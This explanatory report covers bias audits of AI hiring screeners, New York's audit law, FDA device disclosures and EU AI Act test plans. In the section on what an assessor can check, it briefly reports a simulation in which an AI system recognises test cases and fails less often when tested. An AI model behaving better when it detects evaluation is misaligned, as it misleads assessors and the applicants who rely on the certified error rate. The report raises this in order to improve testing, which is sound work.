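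An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, provided it contributes any data of its own. Suppose the company's client pooled its 2,000 applicants with those of another employer, where the screener selected half of the 1,600 applicants in each group. In the pooled data, the selection rate would be 46.6% for group B and 50% for group A. Both employers could then publish a ratio of 0.93, although the ratio among the first employer's own applicants would still be 0.66. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. They found identical results in reports that different employers had posted for tools from the vendor HireVue.

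Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. By the city's definition it cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1 because the auditor had not used the group with the highest selection rate as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of group A and 45% of group B. Group B's ratio is 0.75 compared with the small group and 0.90 compared with group A. Leaving the small group out of the comparison, as the 2% rule may allow, raises group B's ratio from below four-fifths to above it.

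One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. None of this proves that anyone chose a method in order to pass.

### Would another auditor reach the same verdict?

Two competent analyses of the same hiring system can disagree, as they did for pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants through online games. Its own researchers had found no group differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the independent study of 4 million applications described earlier, got the same result when it pooled all positions. The company's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the study examined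 772 positions separately, 17.6% of them showed adverse impact on Black applicants, or 10.6% after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For Hispanic applicants, the correction reduced the share from 6.1% to 0.8%.

In a study funded by pymetrics, other researchers inspected seven of the company's models and found that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. All of these findings can be true. The separate analysis is the better test of discrimination, because selection is assessed job by job under US guidelines and people apply for particular jobs. But only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the data end in December 2022, before New York began to enforce its law.

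Two public bodies also disagreed about the same set of New York audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller's December 2025 review found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one. Both were checking compliance with the law rather than bias in the tools. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook, so careless checking probably explains the difference better than honest disagreement does. A proper test of agreement would have several auditors independently assess the same screener on the same applicants, then compare their verdicts.

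### Enforcement since the Comptroller's review

The Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". The agency waited for complaints and had received two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. So few complaints are weak evidence that applicants were satisfied, because rejected applicants usually cannot tell whether a tool was used or how it treated others.

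In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's head at the time told the city council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. DCWP has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

Mayuga's successor, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office within DCWP to handle complaints about AI. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees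 but does not change the audits.

### What auditors and employers report

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York's audits. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it leaves key terms undefined. Auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed, and some worried that the loose rules would let others pick favourable figures. According to Wright and colleagues, interviewees also said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule.

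The auditors' account differs greatly from the figure of nine ratios in 386. Auditors see the results that employers withhold, so their view deserves some weight. But they sell audits and may gain if people believe that tools need more of them, and 16 interviews cannot show what share of tools has a problem. The survey of employers by Wright and colleagues may instead understate problems, because an employer that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to answer. Only 26 employers replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

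In New York, the law largely determines which metrics auditors use. Nearly all the audits that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the required groups, which leave out age and disability. The required ratios also do not show whether a tool rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that, beyond these ratios, auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

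Audits usually use the four-fifths rule as the threshold, although Local Law 144 does not mention a threshold. The cutoff applied to the tool's own score varies more. In its published analyses, pymetrics counted scores above 0.5 as a recommendation, but some clients divided applicants into three or five tiers. If an employer interviews only the top tier, a test at 0.5 does not measure how the employer selects applicants for interviews.

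Buscemi and colleagues write that organisations often struggle to turn the EU AI Act's duties into tests they can apply consistently, and that European countries are unevenly prepared. This is their assessment, not a survey result. Outside help may also be scarce. The UK had more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, but independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

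### What makers of medical devices disclose

Medical devices face stricter checks than hiring tools, yet the public often learns little about how manufacturers tested them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of 691 such devices.

| Information | Summaries that omit it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
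| When the data were collected | 55.9% |
| Number of test sites | 81.6% |
| Demographic make-up of the patients | 95.5% |

Where the summaries gave figures, the median study had 300 participants and the median number of sites was four. If half of 300 patients have the disease and the device detects 90% of those cases, the margin of error on that detection rate is about 5 percentage points. For a group that makes up a fifth of the patients, it is about 11 points, so a typical study could easily miss a serious weakness in a minority group.

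Results for separate groups are rare even in research papers. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products. In 392 of them, the researchers stated how many patients belonged to particular age, sex or ethnic groups, but only 77 studies (14% of the total) also included the product's performance for those groups. Most research teams therefore had at least some of the data they needed for a comparison.

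*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covered 20 products approved in Japan and found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of them. Their package inserts also contained no results for individual sites. Three products had results for different makes of scanner. One of these detected 69% of lung nodules on Canon machines and 65% on GE machines.

A manufacturer may have compared groups without publishing the results, and the FDA's reviewers see far more than the public summary. The summaries show only that manufacturers recorded patients' demographics for at least 4.5% of the devices, and the true share could be much higher. Whether a test was never done or its results were not published, a hospital choosing a product cannot check that the device works for its patients. The distinction matters to a regulator, because publishing an existing result costs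 almost nothing, while a new study may take years.

The same uncertainty will probably arise with CV screeners in the EU. Their technical files must contain accuracy figures for specific groups, but providers do not have to publish the files.

### Which tests predict harm

The New York audits and the device summaries cannot show which test best predicts harm, because they do not record what later happened to applicants or patients. Nearly all the New York auditors also used the same ratio, so researchers cannot check whether a matched-pair test or a comparison of true positive rates would predict harm better. The worst tools may be missing from the New York data if employers withheld their audits.

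To learn which tests best predict harm, researchers could put perhaps 50 hiring screeners through several tests before launch and then measure the harm they cause in use. For example, recruiters could judge a random sample of the applicants each screener had rejected, without knowing its decisions, and count how many from each group were qualified. The researchers could then check which tests had best identified the screeners that wrongly rejected the most people. Employers would have to keep those applications and let outsiders examine them, and they would have the same reason to refuse as they have to withhold a bad audit.

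## From test plan to conformity file

Until researchers find out which tests best predict harm, each provider has to choose its own tests and justify the choice. It should do so before it sees any results. A provider that chooses afterwards can pick the definition of error that gives the lowest rate, pool jobs until a gap disappears, or raise a tolerance from 10 points to 12.

European standards bodies want providers to write these decisions down. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, defines a test plan as a written document that sets out the aims, means and schedule of the tests. The plan belongs in the provider's risk management file. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (draft, October 2025) also requires plans to contain numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting a result,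 and to describe the test conditions so that someone else can repeat the test.

### From harms to a locked test set

The company starts by listing what could go wrong and for whom. Its screener could reject qualified people, reject them more often in one group, react to names, misread scans, lose applications or work badly for a new client. Outsiders can add to this list. The quality draft uses recruitment as its example of when a provider needs to consult workers and their representatives to learn which impacts to investigate. Applicants with disabilities might point out that some of them send plain-text CVs because their software handles tables badly.

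The company then sets a metric, a tolerance and a decision rule for each harm. It can calculate sample sizes only after this step, because they depend on the tolerance and on how well it expects the screener to perform. The 2,000 applicants from its first test are useful for estimating that performance, but they can no longer serve as the final test because the company is about to change the screener based on their results.

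For the final test, the company collects new applications and has recruiters judge them without seeing the screener's decisions. Someone outside the development team keeps this data. The developers use the old data for all exploratory work, such as comparing versions, searching for badly served subgroups, testing damaged CVs and trying out attacks. If they find a new problem, the company can still add it to the test plan, as long as nobody has opened the final data.

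Before opening it, the company freezes the screener and computes a digital fingerprint of the software and the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters either file. If an outside party holds a dated copy of the fingerprint, the company can later prove that it set its limits first.

### A one-page plan for the CV screener

This plan assumes that the developers have reduced the true error rate to 18% and the true gap in true positive rates to 2 points. Each sample size in the table for an error rate or a gap gives a screener of that quality about an 80% chance of passing.

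| Risk | Metric | Tolerance | Test | Sample needed | If the screener does not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Share of all decisions that are wrong | 20% | Exact upper limit, 95% confidence | 2,400 random applicants | No launch |
| Rejecting qualified people more often in one group | Gap in true positive rates | 10 points | Equivalence test | 220 qualified applicants from group B and 800 from group A | No launch |
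| Reacting to names | Gap in selection rates between matched pairs | 1 point | Equivalence test for pairs | 8,100 pairs, if there is no real gap | Remove names from CVs and test again |
| Unequal access to interviews | Ratio of selection rates | 0.8 | Ratio with 95% interval | Same applicants | Check the labels and explain the ratio |
| Misreading poor scans | Increase in wrong decisions compared with clean copies | 3 points | Upper limit for the paired difference, 95% confidence | 1,700 applications, if the true increase is 1.5 points | Send scans to a recruiter |
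| Losing applications | Share lost | 0.1% | No losses, 95% confidence | 2,995 applications | Repair the fault and start again |
| Harm to small groups, such as women over 50 in group B | Gap in selection rates | 10 points | Interval compared with the tolerance | Often more than the company can find | Publish the interval and tell employers the result is undecided |
| Poor performance for a new client | Error rate among that client's applicants | 25% | Exact upper limit, 95% confidence | 230 of that client's applicants | The client does not use the screener |

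The ratio of selection rates only triggers an explanation, because the groups' different base rates alone would put it below 0.8.

Several tests can use the same applicants. A random sample of 2,400 contains about 480 people from group B, of whom about 144 are qualified. The company therefore adds about 250 people from that group and counts them only in the comparison between groups. Recruiters must judge about 2,650 applications, which takes around 440 hours at ten minutes each. The name pairs and the check for lost applications need no judgments from recruiters.

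A screener as good as the company hopes would have an 80% chance of passing each of the tests for wrong decisions, true positive rates and names. If the tests were independent, it would pass all three only about half the time. Raising each chance to 95% would take roughly 50% to 75% more cases and bring the chance of passing all three to 86%.

The table has no row for attacks because a series of failed attacks does not give a failure rate. The plan can instead specify the attackers' access and working hours, and require a repair for every attack that succeeds. The experiment with recruiters comes last, once the screener is frozen, because a later change to the screener could alter how recruiters respond to its recommendations.

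### Running the test once

Suppose the new version makes 455 errors among the 2,400 random applicants. The error rate is 19.0%, with an upper confidence limit of 20.3%. The plan allows at most 447 errors, so the result is inconclusive and the company cannot launch. It may add applicants only if the plan provided for this and set the stricter limits required when the data are analysed more than once.

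The company should keep this result in the file even if a later version passes. Otherwise, an assessor cannot tell whether a pass came on the first attempt or the seventh. The applicants' records now become part of the development data, so the next version needs to be tested on new applicants.

Testing on fresh applicants does not fully solve the problem of repeated attempts, because each unacceptable version tested is another chance for one to pass by luck. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) simulated sequences of 24 tests, each with 400 cases and a maximum acceptable failure rate below 5%. About 70% of the versions had a true failure rate of 2%, and the rest had a rate of exactly 5%, which counts as unacceptable. The simulation compared three rules for choosing the significance level of each test.

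| Rule | Sequences with at least one false pass | Acceptable versions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Same level every time | 23% | 94% |
| Halve the level with each attempt | 1% | 21% |
| Earn a looser level by passing and lose it by failing | 34% | 92% |

Halving gives strong protection but eventually blocks almost every good version. deVadoss presents the third rule, α-investing, as a compromise that limits the share of false passes among all passes. But in this simulation it did worse than using the same level every time, even on that measure (2.7% compared with 1.6%). It does have a mathematical guarantee, which would matter more if most versions were bad.

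A company that expects only a few attempts can more simply divide the 5% by the number of attempts it allows itself and put that in the plan. This keeps the overall risk across those attempts within 5%. With three attempts, the number of errors the screener could make would fall only slightly, from 447 to about 438.

### Who sets the limits

The company chose every tolerance in its plan, and prEN 18228 would leave that choice with providers. The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but, according to CEN-CENELEC's scope statement, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The criteria must cover individual risks and the overall risk that remains, and an annex covers interference with fundamental rights. Providers must also take account of the state of the art, which means generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research. This could be a low bar. If every screener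 on the market wrongly rejects a fifth of qualified applicants, a provider could argue that another screener with the same error rate is acceptable.

The argument for letting providers set the numbers is that uses differ too much for a common limit. Wrongly rejecting a surgeon has different consequences from wrongly rejecting a seasonal warehouse worker, and the provider knows the product and its customers best. But the provider also earns money from a launch, while applicants suffer most of the harm from the screener's errors. Requiring "objective" criteria lets others check whether the screener meets them, but the provider can still choose lenient ones.

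In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl want a public authority to set the limits instead. A public limit would give a certificate a definite meaning, because anyone could confirm or refute the certificate by repeating the test against the same limit. It would also affect civil liability. Their model is aviation, where engineers set a maximum failure probability for each function based on how critical it is.

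Aviation also shows how much depends on that first judgment. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its specification required, but Boeing had underestimated the danger of a faulty sensor signal. An authority could make similar mistakes with hiring tools, where it has far less experience. It would also get little feedback on whether its limit was right, because wrongly rejected applicants usually never find out, whereas aircraft accidents are impossible to overlook.

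A third position is that the people who bear the errors should have a say. The October 2025 quality draft from CEN-CENELEC partly supports this, but its general rule is only that providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. Applicants are also hard to consult, because they have no organisation and their interests conflict. A qualified applicant wants few wrongful rejections, while someone who narrowly misses the standard benefits from a lenient screener. Few people could say whether 20% is a better limit than 18%. It would be easier for them to say how many unnecessary interviews are worth holding to avoid overlooking one qualified person, and the provider could turn their answer into tolerances.

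For common uses such as CV screening, public default limits seem best, provided that providers may depart from them if they publish their reasons. The authority could start from recruiters' measured error rates and ask applicants' and workers' groups which errors matter most. Unusual systems would still need their own limits, but their providers could use the defaults as an example.

### Openness in standard-setting

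If Europe adopts default limits, they may well come from JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards. The public cannot easily follow its work. In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the process, and it wanted the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes made public.

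The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private, "market driven and consensus-based" activity. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21 but do not draft the standards. The Commission reviews each finished standard and can refuse to cite it in the Official Journal. It had earlier told the complainant that it had no documents showing who the experts work for.

The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, calls these issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished standards, but left open whether this extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

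The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of standards is meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, which do not bind those bodies. Publishing affiliations would be a modest step that would let outsiders see whether the people who write the rules for bias tests work for companies that have to pass those tests.

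### What an assessor can check

A good file lets an assessor find many faults without running the system. For example, the assessor could see from the counts that a finding of "no significant difference" rested on only 120 qualified applicants from group B. Other claims depend on facts outside the file.

| Claim | What the file can show | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company set its limits before the test | A plan and fingerprint that an outside party dated | Nothing, if the outside party is reliable |
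| The error rate is below 20% | Whether the counts support the calculation | Whether new applicants give a similar rate |
| The labels are right | The recruiters' instructions and how often they agreed | Independent judgments of a random part of the sample |
| Developers never saw the test data | Access logs and a search for duplicate applicants | A test on applications the company never had |
| Names make no difference | The pairs and the decisions | New pairs with other names, run on the version for sale |

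A fresh test can be much smaller than the original if it only needs to catch large misstatements. Suppose the file gives an error rate of 18%. A test on 400 new applicants would reject that figure about 95% of the time if the true rate were 25%, but only about a quarter of the time if it were 20%.

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, notified bodies can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and they must run their own tests if the provider's do not satisfy them. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, note that the same provisions apply to AI in regulated products. Notified bodies do not request or run tests for CV screeners.

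Under self-assessment, the provider describes the population, sets the limits, hires the people who label the data and interprets the result. deVadoss simulated honest and dishonest descriptions of the population. When the true failure rate was above the limit, an honest provider passed 0.2% of the time, while one that exaggerated the share of easy cases to improve its chances passed 46% of the time. An assessor could detect the exaggeration by comparing the declared mix of cases with records from actual use, but such records may not exist before launch.

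A test can also understate a system's failure rate if the system recognises that it is being tested. In another simulation by deVadoss, a system with a true failure rate of 6% failed 60% less often whenever it recognised a test case. If it recognised all of them, it passed a test with a 5% failure limit 74% of the time. The proposed remedy is to choose test cases secretly from ordinary traffic and judge the results later. An assessor could do this before launch by running the screener on a client's incoming applications without using its decisions.

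An outside assessor does not guarantee a good test. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, report that scholars have criticised the system for relying on private assessors under contract to the providers they assess. They also doubt that all the procedures borrowed from product law suit the risks of AI. Even so, an assessor who tests the system on new applicants can find errors that the company has missed or would prefer not to find.

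### When a changed system needs new tests

The evidence in the file applies to one version of the screener. Under the AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The quality draft from CEN-CENELEC requires validation before the release of any modification, however small, and procedures that link each version to its evidence.

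The company can decide beforehand which changes require which tests. A new PDF reader requires the scan test and the check for lost applications. A different cutoff changes the error rates and the gaps between groups, so the company has to measure both again. Retraining the screener, or replacing the language model inside it, requires running the whole test plan again with new applicants. If the company rents that model from a supplier, its contract should require notice of updates, because otherwise the file may describe an outdated version of the screener.

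In the United States, makers of medical devices can agree such rules with the regulator. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, their likely benefits and risks, and the methods and pass marks it will use to test them. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of an X-ray tool could retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that each version still detects enough tumours.

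This saves time and rewards manufacturers for planning ahead, but small losses can add up. If each update is allowed to lower the share of tumours detected by 1 percentage point, five updates could lower it by 5 points without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version.

Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* whether an auditor can identify in advance which updates would leave a bias result unchanged. The owner supplies a sample of the current model's decisions and describes the family of models that might replace it. The auditor estimates the gap in selection rates and searches the family for models with the same gap. A 2022 method required a new model to give the same answers on the audited cases, which ruled out most useful updates.

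To find one suitable model among |F| candidates, with an error of at most ε and a probability of at least 1 − δ, a sufficient number of cases is of the order of

18/ε² × ln(8|F|/δ)

For 100 candidates, an error of 5 points and 95% certainty, this gives about 70,000 cases. For 1,000 candidates, it gives about 86,000, so the sample size depends much more on the precision required than on the number of models. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real audits may need far fewer cases. If the family has no limit on its complexity, no sample is large enough.

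In small experiments, Ajarra and Basu considered replacing a simple model with neural networks or random forests. With 1,000 cases, their estimates of the gap were off by 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on data about students. The method could help the company narrow down its candidates, but the model it chooses would still need the full test, because a new screener can select the same share of each group as before but choose less qualified people.

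### A claim with an expiry date

Even an unchanged screener can become less accurate as applicants and jobs change. The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after launch, but it sets no confidence level for the original result and no expiry date for the assessment under internal control. deVadoss proposes that a claim of conformity state its confidence level and when it expires. The company's claim might read: "Version 4 makes wrong decisions on fewer than 20% of applications for office jobs in Germany, with 95% confidence, for the next 50,000 applications." It would also name a fallback, such as recruiters reading every CV, for when the claim expires or monitoring raises an alarm.

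In deVadoss's worked example, the maximum failure rate is 5% and the confidence level 97.5%, so a system tested on 400 cases may fail at most 11 times. The result applies only to the exact configuration tested, including its prompts and tools, and any change to that configuration would count as a substantial modification. That seems too strict, because a security patch that leaves every decision the same should not require a new assessment. The Act's exception for planned changes is more practical.

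The argument for an expiry date is stronger, because monitoring can miss gradual decline. deVadoss simulated systems whose failure rate suddenly rose from 2%. When it rose to 20%, the monitor always detected the change, after 55 cases on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor detected the change within 1,000 cases in only 45% of runs. A scheduled retest would give the provider another chance to find the problem. These simulations do not show how often real systems decline in this way.

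If regulators count only the AI system's failures, switching to the fallback will always look like an improvement, even when recruiters then take weeks longer to answer applicants. deVadoss therefore wants incident reports to include how often people had to take over and what problems this caused.

The proposal doesn't specify how long a claim should remain valid. A fixed period is somewhat arbitrary, but a provider could base it on how quickly its applicant pool has changed in the past, and shorten it for a new kind of client. For the CV screener, renewing the error-rate claim with 2,400 new applicants would take recruiters about 400 hours. That is reasonable once a year for a tool that processes 50,000 applications, but hard to justify for one that processes 3,000.
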